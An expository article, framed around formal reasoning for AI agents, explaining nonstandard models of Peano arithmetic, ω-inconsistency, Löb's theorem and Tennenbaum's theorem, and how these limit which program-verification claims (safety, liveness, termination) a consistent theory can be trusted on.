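# Nonstandard models and ω-inconsistency in formal reasoning about AI agents

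## What a consistent theory can get wrong about the whole numbers (1931 to 1955)

A formal theory consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. A consistent theory can still prove false statements, such as that a computer program stops when it really runs for ever. Such a theorem holds only in nonstandard models of arithmetic, which are structures that obey the usual axioms for the whole numbers but contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Logicians established most of the basic facts between 1931 and 1955. Their results matter for artificial agents because some proposed agents act on whatever they can prove, and because engineers use formal proofs to certify software.

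The simplest example uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, treats each number as the code of a piece of text, and stops if that text is a proof in PA of 0=1. PA is consistent, as Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA, so the program never stops. Adding the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a new theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), which immediately proves that the program stops. The new theory is still consistent, so this false theorem never contradicts any of its other theorems.

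People have written out such programs in full, usually as Turing machines, idealised computers with a fixed list of internal states and an unlimited tape. *Logical independence*, a page by bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies small Turing machines, describes a machine that lists the proofs of ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory, and halts if it reaches a proof of 0=1. Let BB(k) be the largest number of steps that any halting k-state machine takes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that if a k-state machine searches ZF for a contradiction, then ZF cannot settle the value of BB(k). If it could, one could prove ZF consistent by running the machine for that many steps and seeing that it had not halted. The machines have become small, and bbchallenge's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026) lists one with 372 states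 that never halts, although PA can neither prove nor refute that it halts.

### Proofs as numbers

PA has symbols for zero, for the successor of a number (the number plus one), for addition and for multiplication. Seven axioms govern them. Zero is not a successor, distinct numbers have distinct successors, and every number other than zero is a successor. The other four define addition and multiplication step by step: x + 0 = x, x + (y+1) = (x+y) + 1, x·0 = 0, and x·(y+1) = x·y + x. Then comes induction, a template that yields one axiom for each formula φ in the language:

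φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. The template yields infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check proofs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes, checking whether a given sentence fits the template is a routine mechanical task.

None of these axioms is about proofs, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to express statements about proofs as statements about numbers. He gave each symbol a number, for example 1 for zero and 3 for successor, and encoded a string of symbols as a product of successive primes with those numbers as exponents. The string S0, which stands for the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. A proof is a list of formulas, so Gödel encoded it the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. Factoring a code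 recovers the string or list it stands for. Gödel then gave 45 definitions, each mechanically checkable, that start with "x is divisible by y" and end with "x is a proof of y". Definition 46, "x is provable", is the only one for which he would not assert that a mechanical check exists, because it calls for a search through all proofs, with no bound on their size.

The arithmetical formula Prf(n, φ) expresses "n codes a proof of φ". For any particular number n, PA proves Prf(n, φ) if n codes a proof of φ, and proves ¬Prf(n, φ) if it does not. The sentence □φ abbreviates ∃x Prf(x, φ), "there is a proof of φ", and Con(PA) abbreviates ¬□(0=1).

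Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by their quantifiers, and three classes matter here:

- A Σ1 sentence has the form "for some n, a checkable fact holds of n". Examples are □φ and "this run eventually stops".
- A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, a checkable fact holds of n". Examples are Con(PA) and "the system never enters a forbidden state".
- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that a checkable fact holds", as in "every request is eventually answered".

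PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because if some number n fits the description, a proof can name n and write out the calculation. PA likewise refutes every false Π1 sentence by naming a counterexample. No consistent extension of PA can therefore prove a false Π1 sentence, since the extension would also contain the refutation. But a consistent extension can prove a false Σ1 sentence. Refuting such a sentence requires excluding infinitely many candidates at once, and PA may have no proof that does so.

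### A model with extra numbers

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of PA. We can get a different model by adding a new name c to the language and adding to PA the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction from this enlarged theory would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to c > 1,000. But the ordinary numbers satisfy PA and all of those axioms if c stands for 1,001, so no such derivation exists and the enlarged theory is consistent. It is also first-order, meaning that its variables range over individual numbers and never over sets or properties of numbers. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, and in a model of this one c names an element larger than every standard number. This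 is called a compactness argument.

Such a model starts with the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The nonstandard number c is larger than all of them. Above c are c+1, c+2 and so on, and below it are c−1, c−2 and so on, forming a block ordered like the integers, both negative and positive. Subtracting 1 from c repeatedly never reaches a standard number. In *Nonstandard Models of Arithmetic* (2019), the mathematician John Baez explains why there must be many blocks. Half of c, rounded down, is also nonstandard, and it differs from c by a nonstandard number, so it belongs to a different block. There are infinitely many more blocks between any two.

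Thoralf Skolem found the first models of this kind, using a different construction. *Über die Nicht-charakterisierbarkeit der Zahlenreihe* (Skolem, 1934) shows that no finite or countable set of sentences with variables only for numbers characterises the number series, as its full German title states. According to the logician Alasdair Urquhart's *History of nonstandard models of PA* (2003), Gödel reviewed an earlier Skolem paper and remarked that the 1931 incompleteness theorem already shows that no axiom system can characterise the numbers. The review did not mention Skolem's stronger result, that even the set of all true arithmetical sentences fails to do so.

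The construction with c also gives the stronger result if it starts from all the true sentences instead of from PA. The resulting model has extra numbers but agrees with the ordinary numbers on every sentence of arithmetic. So a theory can have models with extra numbers without being wrong about the ordinary ones. PA has such models, but everything it proves must also hold in the standard model. A consistent theory can be wrong about the ordinary numbers only if it has no standard model.

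### Why PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and ω-inconsistent

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA). The proof starts from a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose PA proved G. Some specific number would code that proof, and PA could verify this by computation, so PA would also prove □G, and therefore ¬G. PA would then be inconsistent. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves Con(PA) → G. If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G and would therefore be inconsistent.

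The running example, PA + ¬Con(PA), is consistent. Suppose it were inconsistent. Then PA alone would prove that ¬Con(PA) implies 0=1, and since PA proves 0≠1, PA would prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, but PA is consistent.

Let P(n) be the property "n codes a proof in PA of 0=1". The added axiom ¬Con(PA) is the sentence "some n has property P". But no number has this property, because PA is consistent, and for each particular n this can be checked mechanically. So PA proves ¬P(0), ¬P(1), ¬P(2) and so on, and the larger theory inherits these proofs. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves "some n has property P" and also proves, for each standard n, that n lacks P. (The Greek letter ω, omega, is the usual name for the sequence 0, 1, 2, ...) No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of the sentences ¬P(n).

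Since the theory is consistent, it has a model, and in that model some element satisfies P. No standard number satisfies P, so this element is nonstandard and larger than every standard number. In the model, the search program "stops" after a nonstandard number of steps. For every standard number n, the theory proves that the program runs for more than n steps, and it never proves that the program has stopped by any particular step.

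Any proof in PA is also a proof in PA + ¬Con(PA), so the larger theory proves its own inconsistency, although it is consistent. Gödel had already built a consistent but ω-inconsistent theory in 1931 by adding the negation of the undecidable sentence G.

### Four properties that people confuse

Gödel introduced ω-consistency as a technical assumption for the first incompleteness theorem, which states that theories of this sort leave some arithmetical sentence neither provable nor refutable. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if a different sentence is used. ω-consistency remains useful because consistency is much weaker than truth, and several properties lie between them. For theories in the language of arithmetic that include the basic axioms, each property in the table implies the ones above it but not the one below.

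| Property | What it demands | A theory that has it but lacks the next |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No proof of 0=1 | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Σ1-soundness | Every provable Σ1 sentence is true | Weak induction plus a failure of stronger induction |
| ω-consistency | No property P for which the theory proves "some n has P" and also refutes P(0), P(1), P(2), ... | PA + "PA is ω-inconsistent" |
| Truth of all theorems | Every theorem holds of the standard numbers | |

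Σ1-soundness matters most for programs. A theory is Σ1-sound if, whenever it proves that a machine halts, the machine does halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using Gödel-style wording, calls this property 1-consistency because it is ω-consistency restricted to the simplest properties P.

The example in the second row shows how a theory can be ω-inconsistent and still be right about halting. It starts with a weak theory, which has the basic axioms and induction only for Σ1 formulas, and adds an axiom that induction fails for some more complicated property. This axiom means that the property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, yet fails for some number. But for any standard n, the theory can prove that the property holds of n by starting at 0 and applying the step n times. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent. However, logicians have shown that the added axiom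 does not let it prove any new Σ1 sentences, so every halting claim it proves is true.

The false axiom in the third row is a more complex sentence than any halting claim. An argument modelled on Gödel's second theorem shows that PA remains ω-consistent when this axiom is added, so an ω-consistent theory can still prove a false sentence.

The opposite can also happen once the language contains more than arithmetic. PA with the extra name c, from the compactness construction, proves "something equals c" and also proves c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. This theory is technically ω-inconsistent, even though every theorem that doesn't mention c is true.

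A forum post, *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, gives in passing the usual argument that PA itself is Σ1-sound. If PA proves that a machine halts after some number of steps, the statement holds in every model of PA, including the standard numbers, so the number of steps is a standard number. This argument assumes that the standard numbers satisfy the axioms. Hardly anyone doubts that assumption for PA, but it is false for PA + ¬Con(PA), and one cannot tell this from the outward form of that theory or from the rules a program uses to check its proofs.

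### Löb's theorem

If PA's theorems are all true, it is natural to want PA to prove as much, at least one sentence at a time: "if φ is provable, then φ", or □φ → φ. Logicians call such an axiom a reflection principle. The answer to how many of them PA proves came from a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability, a kind of mirror image of Gödel's G. Is it provable? Georg Kreisel pointed out a year later that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. For the normal way of expressing it, Lob (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that the sentence is a theorem, and in fact proved something much more general:

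If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The general form was the suggestion of the paper's anonymous referee, who, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, was Henkin.

The proof needs three facts about □, now known as the derivability conditions. If PA proves φ, it proves □φ. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), so provability respects the ordinary step from "φ" and "φ implies ψ" to "ψ". And PA proves □φ → □□φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ, and take a sentence L, built by Gödel's method, for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Then PA proves each of the following:

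1. □L → □(□L → φ), from the definition of L and the first two conditions.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by applying the second condition again.
3. □L → □φ, because □L already gives □□L.
4. □L → φ, by the assumption that □φ → φ.
5. L, because line 4 is what L is equivalent to.
6. □L, because PA has just proved L.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Löb also gives a version in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If the quoted sentence is true, then A follows. But this is what the quoted sentence says, so it is true, and therefore A is true. The same argument "proves" any sentence. In PA it yields a theorem instead of a paradox, because provability replaces truth and one can step from □φ to φ only if PA proves □φ → φ.

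So PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication useless. When φ is 0=1, the reflection principle □(0=1) → 0=1 is another way to write Con(PA), so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of this result.

Löb's theorem also has a consequence for models, which generalises the running example. If PA does not prove a sentence φ, then it does not prove □φ → φ either, so PA together with □φ and ¬φ is consistent and has a model. In that model φ is false, but some element x satisfies Prf(x, φ). Since φ has no actual proof, x cannot be a standard number. It is a nonstandard "proof", which satisfies PA's formal definition of a proof but does not encode a finite derivation that anyone could write down.

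### Trusting each proof and trusting all of them

PA does much better with single proofs. Fix a sentence φ and a standard number n. PA proves

Prf(n, φ) → φ,

that is, "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". To see this, look at n and check. If n does code a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem of PA, and PA proves any implication that ends in φ. If n does not, PA proves ¬Prf(n, φ), and the implication holds because its first half is false. One or the other case applies to every n. The argument makes no assumption about whether PA is sound.

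PA proves Prf(n, φ) → φ separately for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it proves the generalisation ∀x(Prf(x, φ) → φ) only when it proves φ. This follows from Löb's theorem, because the generalisation is logically equivalent to □φ → φ. Nonstandard models explain the difference. To be provable, the generalisation must hold for every element of every model of PA, including any nonstandard "proofs" of sentences that are false in that model.

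PA can even formalise the case check above, and so prove that for every x the corresponding instance is provable in PA. It still cannot drop the word "provable" and assert the instances together. (Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that the series of instances expresses the consistency of PA better than the single sentence Con(PA) does.)

Someone who reasons in PA can accept the conclusion of any PA proof they have checked, because checking the proof amounts to deriving its conclusion. A general rule for accepting the conclusions of PA proofs not yet seen, which someone else may have produced, goes beyond PA. We can get this rule by adding the reflection principles to PA as new axioms. These principles are all true because PA is sound, and their restriction to Σ1 sentences is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA. But the result is a new theory with more proofs, and Löb's theorem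 applies to that theory and its own □ just as before.

### Why no further axiom removes the extra numbers

The problem cannot be fixed by adding an axiom that every number is standard, or that every proof has standard length, because the language of PA cannot express such an axiom. Suppose a formula S(x) were true of exactly the standard elements of some nonstandard model. It would hold of 0, and whenever it held of x it would hold of x+1. By induction it would then hold of every element, including the nonstandard ones, which contradicts the supposition. This implies the overspill lemma: if a formula holds of all the standard numbers in a nonstandard model, it also holds of some nonstandard element. The logician Richard Kaye credits the lemma to Robinson in *Tennenbaum's Theorem*.

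Adding a new symbol for "standard" does not rule out nonstandard elements. For any axioms about the symbol that are true of the ordinary numbers, the construction with c still gives a model in which some element counts as "standard" but is larger than every ordinary number.

Another remedy is to strengthen induction. In PA, induction applies only to properties that a formula can express, and being standard is not one of them. In second-order logic, variables can also range over properties, so a single axiom can state induction for every property. That includes being standard, so every element is standard. This is why, as Baez notes, the second-order axioms have a unique model up to isomorphism (any two models are copies of each other), while first-order PA does not.

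That uniqueness depends on the property variables ranging over all properties. A reasoner that works by deriving theorems cannot enforce this, because the axioms and rules of second-order arithmetic form another first-order theory, with two sorts of variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it in this form, with one sort for numbers, the other for properties, and a template of axioms that guarantees a property for each formula in the language. The compactness construction works on this theory as it did on PA. The resulting models contain nonstandard numbers, and their property variables do not range over the property of being standard, so induction cannot be applied to that property.

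Second-order arithmetic, the stronger theory, can develop all ordinary analysis and algebra. It also proves Con(PA), so it proves that the search program from the beginning never stops. But the same problem arises for a program that looks for a contradiction in second-order arithmetic itself. Adding the false axiom that second-order arithmetic is inconsistent gives a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent, and that wrongly proves this program stops. A better set of rules could not capture the full second-order reading either. Under that reading the axioms settle every arithmetical sentence correctly, so a mechanical system that derived all their consequences and nothing else would list every truth of arithmetic and no falsehood. Gödel's first theorem rules out such a system.

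The ω-rule would close the gap. It lets us infer "every n has P" from all the premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Adding it to PA + ¬Con(PA) immediately yields a contradiction. But each application requires infinitely many premises, so the rule can't be used in a finite proof.

### Computing in a nonstandard model

PA cannot exclude nonstandard numbers, but Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that a computer cannot do arithmetic with them. A model is recursive if its elements can be labelled with ordinary numbers so that programs compute its addition, multiplication and order. The ordinary numbers are trivially recursive, and Tennenbaum proved that no other countable model of PA is.

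The proof that Kaye presents uses overspill. It starts from a result in computability theory that there are two disjoint sets of numbers, A and B, such that a program can list each of them, but no program can decide any set that contains all of A and none of B. For example, A can represent the programs that halt with output 0, and B those that halt with output 1. In a nonstandard model M, for each standard k, searches limited to numbers below k never place the same item in both A and B. By overspill, the same holds for some nonstandard limit ζ. Let C be the set of standard numbers that a search below ζ places in A. C contains every true member of A, since the search for each one ends at a standard number, which is less than ζ. C also contains no member of B, so by the earlier result no program can decide C.

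Some element a of M encodes all of C, in the sense that for every standard n, a is divisible by the nth prime exactly when n belongs to C. Now suppose a program could compute addition in M. To find out whether n belongs to C, let p be the nth prime, and search for an element y and a remainder r smaller than p such that the sum of p copies of y, plus r, equals a. PA proves that division with remainder always works, so the search ends. If r is 0, then n is in C; otherwise it is not. This procedure would decide C, which no program can do, so no program computes addition in M. A similar argument shows that no program computes multiplication in M either.

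All countable nonstandard models have the same order. The standard numbers come first, followed by blocks that are each ordered like the integers, and the blocks themselves are arranged like the fractions. A program can compute this order, but no program can compute addition in such a model.

A program can still list the axioms of PA + ¬Con(PA), check its proofs and print its theorems, including the theorem that the search for a PA proof of 0=1 ends. But no program can compute the arithmetic of any countable model of this theory. Tennenbaum's theorem does not supply the missing axiom that would rule out nonstandard numbers, although it seems to single out the standard numbers as the ones a computer can add. Addition is computable if a program returns each sum after a standard number of steps, and no formula of PA can express "standard".

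## Which verified claims about programs can fail (1960s to 1980s)

People have tried to prove programs correct for almost as long as computers have run them. In a 1949 paper quoted in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, Alan Turing advised programmers to "make a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole routine follows. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd attached an assertion to each connection in a program's flow of control, and wanted a rigorous standard for proofs of correctness, equivalence and termination. Tony Hoare recast the method as axioms and rules for program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He called programming "an exact science" because every consequence of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. He wrote that once people had proved the program,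 its compiler and its hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results.

Hoare's statement, now usually written {P}S{Q}, means that if P holds before the program S starts, Q holds when S finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proved that when the program finishes, x = r + y·q and r is less than y. But if y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever. The theorem is still true, because it only describes runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged that the rules "give no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates".

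Hoare also noticed that the paper's nine axioms hold both for the infinite series of whole numbers and for the finite ranges inside computers, under any of three conventions for overflow. Adding an axiom that there is no largest number rules out the finite arithmetics. No further axiom rules out nonstandard arithmetics, so anything proved from PA about a program must also hold for runs over nonstandard numbers.

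### What each kind of claim needs

Suppose a consistent theory T containing PA proves a claim about a program. For every standard number n, PA proves the correct description of the program's state after n steps. From this we can work out when the claim must be true.

If T is consistent and proves that the program never enters a forbidden state, a Π1 claim, then the program never does, even if some of T's axioms are false. If the program did enter a forbidden state, PA could prove that it did so at a particular step, and T would be inconsistent.

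Suppose T proves that a particular run eventually stops, which is a Σ1 claim. If T is Σ1-sound, every Σ1 sentence it proves is true, so the run stops. No weaker condition guarantees this for all programs. If T is not Σ1-sound, it proves some false sentence "some n has property Q", where a program can check Q for each n. Consider a program that tests Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on, and stops when it finds an n with property Q. T proves that this program stops, but the program runs forever.

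If T is Σ1-sound, every Π2 claim it proves is true. Suppose T proves that every request n has an answer m. Then T proves the Σ1 sentence "request 17 has an answer", which is true because T is Σ1-sound. The same argument works for every other request, so the whole claim is true.

Leslie Lamport gave these claims their usual names in 1977. A safety claim is that something bad never happens, and a liveness claim is that something good eventually does. Hoare's {p}S{q} is a safety claim if p and q are checkable, since it means that S never finishes with a wrong result after a permitted start. The division theorem would be true even if someone had proved it in PA + ¬Con(PA).

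### A controller that never shuts down

Suppose a controller adjusts a pump in each cycle n, then checks whether n codes a PA proof of 0=1 and shuts down if it does. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the controller eventually shuts down, but it actually runs forever because no number codes such a proof. Watching a million cycles without a shutdown would not refute the theorem, because the theory also proves that the controller is still running at that point.

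A small change produces a false Π2 claim. The operator now sends a shutdown request in some cycle r, and the controller then checks only numbers greater than r. PA proves that adding redundant lines to any proof gives a longer one. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore proves that every shutdown request eventually succeeds, although none ever does. But if the same theory proves that the pump's pressure never exceeds its limit, that claim is true.

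### Adding a deadline

Suppose the specification requires a program to stop within b(x) steps on every input x, where b is an explicit formula such as x² + 1,000. For any particular x, one can check this by running the program for b(x) steps. The requirement is therefore a Π1 claim, and a consistent theory cannot prove it if it is false. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore cannot prove that the pump controller shuts down within any particular number of cycles, however large.

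The gap returns if b is a program that might itself never produce a value. Let b search for the first PA proof of 0=1 and output its code plus one. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the controller shuts down within b cycles. This theorem combines two claims:

- Whenever b outputs a value v, the controller shuts down within v cycles. This is a Π1 claim, and it is true because b never outputs anything.
- b outputs a value. This is a Σ1 claim, and it is false.

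If b takes an input x, the second claim becomes "for every x, b outputs a value", which is Π2. A proof of it in T is reliable only if T is Σ1-sound, which is the assumption the deadline was supposed to remove. But the two proofs need not use the same theory. An engineer can accept the first claim from any consistent theory, however strong, and prove the second in a weaker theory whose axioms are less open to doubt. The second claim is easier to establish if b uses only addition, multiplication, powers, and loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such programs compute primitive recursive functions, and PA proves that each of these functions always gives a value.

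The table sorts some typical requirements. It assumes that the inputs are finite, so that a number can encode each of them.

| Requirement | Form | What the theory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory use never exceeds the limit | Π1 | Consistency |
| If the sorting routine finishes, its output is in order | Π1 | Consistency |
| The routine finishes within n² steps on a list of length n | Π1 | Consistency |
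| This run eventually stops | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness |
| Every fault is eventually corrected | Π2 | Σ1-soundness |
| After some point, no fault ever occurs again | "for some n, for every m" | More than Σ1-soundness |

The requirement in the last row is harder because no finite stretch of a run can confirm it. Some Σ1-sound theories prove false sentences of this form.

### Hoare logic and the arithmetic it relies on

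Hoare's rules describe how programs change their variables, but facts about arithmetic must come from another theory. The rule for loops, for example, requires an invariant, which is an assertion that each pass through the loop preserves. To show that the invariant implies the desired result, the user must prove an ordinary statement about numbers.

Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, examined how much such a system can prove. Cook first showed that the rules, including some for procedure calls, never derive false conclusions from true premises. A detailed proof was worthwhile because published rules for procedure calls usually contained errors, as did earlier versions of Cook's paper.

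The converse fails. The statement {true}S{false} means that S never finishes, whatever its input. If a mechanical system proved all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, we could decide whether any given program with no input halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never finishes. Either the program would finish or we would find a proof. No program can decide this for all programs, so any mechanical system that proves no false statements of this kind misses some true ones.

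Cook traced the missing proofs to the arithmetic rather than to the program rules. If an oracle supplies every true arithmetical sentence, Hoare's rules prove every true {p}S{q}. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) calls this a restricted form of relative completeness, because the result also requires the assertion language to be expressive. This means that for every starting condition and program, the language has a formula that holds of exactly the possible final states. Arithmetic meets this requirement because a single number can encode a finite run. A loop's invariant can then state that the current values arose from a permitted start after some finite number of passes.

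In a nonstandard model, however, the formula for "some finite number of passes" also covers nonstandard numbers of passes. Bergstra and Tucker (1980), in *Expressiveness and the completeness of Hoare's logic*, showed the difference with a program that counts down from y to 0. If a run consists of ordinary steps, one after another, the program finishes exactly when y is standard. No formula can pick out these starting values in a nonstandard model.

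They also showed that the set of all true arithmetical sentences is the only consistent theory T containing PA for which Hoare's logic proves every {p}S{q} that holds in all models of T. No program can list this set. Their proof uses a program that counts up from 0 until it reaches x. Suppose T proves that 0 has some property φ, that 1 has it, and so on for each standard number. In any model of T, an x that lacks φ must then be nonstandard, so the program cannot reach it in finitely many steps. The statement "started with an x that lacks φ, the program never finishes" therefore holds in every model. If Hoare's logic proved this statement, the proof would contain a loop invariant. For any x lacking φ, the invariant would hold when the counter is 0, pass from each value of the counter to the next, and imply that the counter differs from x. By induction in T, it would hold for every value of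 the counter, including x, which is impossible. Hence T would prove that every x has φ. A theory T for which Hoare's logic proves all such statements therefore obeys the ω-rule, and any theory containing PA that obeys the ω-rule proves all the truths of arithmetic.

PA + ¬Con(PA) shows the mismatch. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a PA proof of 0=1". In every model of this theory, φ fails for some x, and the counting program never reaches that x in finitely many steps. But the theory proves that the program reaches it after x passes. In the theory, the number of steps can be any number in the model, including a nonstandard one, whereas this definition of a run allows only standard numbers of steps.

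The following year they replaced Cook's oracle with whatever a theory can actually derive. Bergstra and Tucker (1981), in *Hoare's logic and Peano's arithmetic*, define a formula SP(p,S), the strongest postcondition, which states that the current values are the result of a finished run of S from a start satisfying p. For any theory T extending PA, they prove that

Hoare's logic over T proves {p}S{q} if and only if T proves SP(p,S) → q.

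So Hoare's rules add nothing to what T proves about finished runs, and they don't correct its errors. If q is the false sentence ¬Con(PA), Hoare's logic over PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that q holds after a program that does nothing. This is possible because q is not a checkable property of the result. If p and q are both checkable, the formula SP(p,S) → q is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and the argument about "never" claims applies.

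Bergstra and Tucker considered PA a good basis for verification because meaningful truths that it cannot prove are "decidedly difficult to find". Their judgement concerns truths that PA misses, but a theory can also prove more than PA because it has a false axiom, and it still passes the same formal test of extending PA.

### Runs that last a nonstandard time

Andréka, Németi and Sain, working in Budapest, resolved the mismatch by changing the definition of a run. *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I* (1982) treats time as part of the model. Each model has three kinds of object: moments of time, data values, and histories, which give the content of a variable at every moment. A run is a set of histories that obeys the program's commands between each moment and the next. The program terminates if it reaches its halt command at some moment, which may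 be nonstandard.

For example, let both time and data be copies of a nonstandard model of PA, and let a program subtract 1 from its variable at each moment until the variable reaches 0. If the variable starts at a nonstandard number c, it holds c − 1 at moment 1, c − 2 at moment 2, and 0 at moment c. In this model the program terminates at moment c, although it is still running at every standard moment.

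Without further axioms, such models allow absurd runs. A variable could change abruptly between the standard moments and the later ones, because there is no first nonstandard moment and a rule that links only b to b+1 would not prevent the jump. Andréka and colleagues therefore add induction over time: if a property holds at moment 0 and carries over from each moment to the next, it holds at every moment. Any property that changes must then change at a particular moment. In *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory II* (1982), they prove from these axioms that a program has at most one run on each input and that a stopped run does not start again.

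The benefit is a completeness theorem. A proof system whose proofs a program can check derives a statement from a theory exactly when the statement holds in all these models of the theory. Andréka and colleagues prove this by translating every statement about programs into a first-order sentence about times, data and histories, and then applying Gödel's completeness theorem. They compare their approach to Leon Henkin's approach to second-order logic, which is complete if property variables need not range over all properties. No such theorem is possible if all runs must take standard time, even for a very small part of the language. Others had instead accepted infinitely long proofs or versions of the ω-rule, but no program can check such proofs.

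If time can be nonstandard, "terminates" no longer means that a real machine stops. In Part II, the countdown program terminates on every input in every model of a few axioms about time, data and histories, as it should. With standard time, the same axioms do not imply this, because the data may include nonstandard inputs. The same kind of argument also shows that the pump controller terminates whenever the data satisfy PA + ¬Con(PA), because in those models its search ends at a nonstandard moment. The completeness theorem guarantees only that a claim is provable exactly when it holds in all the models, and every model of PA + ¬Con(PA) is nonstandard.

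Andréka and colleagues chose axioms about time that hold for ordinary time, so those axioms do not cause this error. If the theory of the data is also true of the ordinary numbers, real runs are among the models, and a program that provably terminates really stops. Safety claims have the opposite problem, because some true ones are not valid under the new semantics. The controller really never finishes, but in some models of PA it finishes at a nonstandard moment, so "the controller never finishes" is not valid over PA, which is why PA cannot prove it.

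Andréka and colleagues also used the new semantics to measure the strength of existing methods. They show that Floyd's method, the basis of Hoare's, amounts to induction over time for properties that do not refer to "all moments" or "some moment". Letting the user say that one moment is later than another allows no new proofs, but letting the user add times together does. This advantage disappears if the theory of the data contains PA, because numbers can then encode histories. Even so, for any such theory that a program can list and that ZFC (standard set theory) proves consistent, there is a program that Floyd's method cannot prove correct from that theory, although ZFC proves it correct in the ordinary sense.

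Researchers disagree about whether nonstandard runs are worth studying. *On Completeness Results of Hoare Logic Relative to the Standard Model* (2017) cites Tennenbaum's theorem, that no program can do the arithmetic of a nonstandard model of PA, and concludes that computing over such models would be meaningless for practical purposes. Xu, Sui and Zhang (2017), in *Completeness of Hoare Logic over Nonstandard Models*, keep nonstandard runs but consider the Hungarian semantics too general to be elegant or useful. They offer a simpler version, in which a run must be finite in the model's sense, and prove the usual Hoare rules complete for it. Bergstra and Tucker had already agreed that nonstandard models are not interesting as data types, but they pointed out that a Hoare logic based on a theory reasons about all of that theory's models. This seems the right answer to the practical objection,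 because a verifier who relies on a false axiom may be proving facts only about nonstandard runs, which no computer performs.

Requiring standard time does not fully fix which programs are correct, either. Andréka and Németi report in *Abstracts for publications in nonstandard dynamic logic* that the standard semantics is not stable in set theory, meaning that whether a program is correct can depend on the model of set theory. *Changing a semantics* (2014) presents explicit time as a way to state one's assumptions, because one can add as many axioms about time as one likes. But no collection of first-order axioms excludes the nonstandard moments.

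### Ranking functions

The usual way to prove that a loop ends is older than these logics. Manna and Waldinger (1976) call it the conventional method and credit it to Floyd. It uses a well-founded order, which has no infinite descending sequence, and a ranking function that assigns an element of that order to each program state. If every pass through the loop lowers the rank, the loop must end, since an endless run would produce an infinite descending sequence. In Hoare's division program, r can serve as the rank if y is at least 1, because each pass reduces r and r is never negative. Proof assistants today often require such a measure before they accept a recursive function.

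If the ranks are whole numbers, the loop can make at most as many passes as its starting rank. Other orders prove termination without giving a limit in advance. Suppose a program processes items in batches, where a is the number of sealed batches left and b is the number of items left in the open batch. Each pass either processes an item, which lowers b by 1, or opens a new batch, which lowers a by 1 and resets b to the size of that batch. If the pairs (a, b) are ordered by a first and then by b, every pass lowers the pair. The program can open only finitely many batches, and each contains finitely many items, so it stops. But if the size of each batch is unknown until the program opens it, nobody can calculate at the start how many passes there will be.

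A ranking argument assumes that the rank always has a value and that the order is truly well-founded. PA + ¬Con(PA) can be wrong about either. For example, let k be the first number that codes a PA proof of 0=1, and let the pump controller's rank in cycle n be k − n. The theory proves that this rank is a whole number and falls by 1 in every cycle until the controller shuts down. But no such k exists, so a program written to compute the rank would search forever.

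We can also choose a rank that is easy to compute and put the error in the order. Let the rank be the cycle number n, and let the order contain the numbers up to the first that codes a PA proof of 0=1. Arrange them in reverse, so that 1 is below 0, 2 is below 1, and so on. Any two numbers can be compared mechanically, and each cycle lowers the rank. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the order has only finitely many members and is therefore well-founded. In fact, the order contains every whole number, so 0, 1, 2, ... is an infinite descending sequence.

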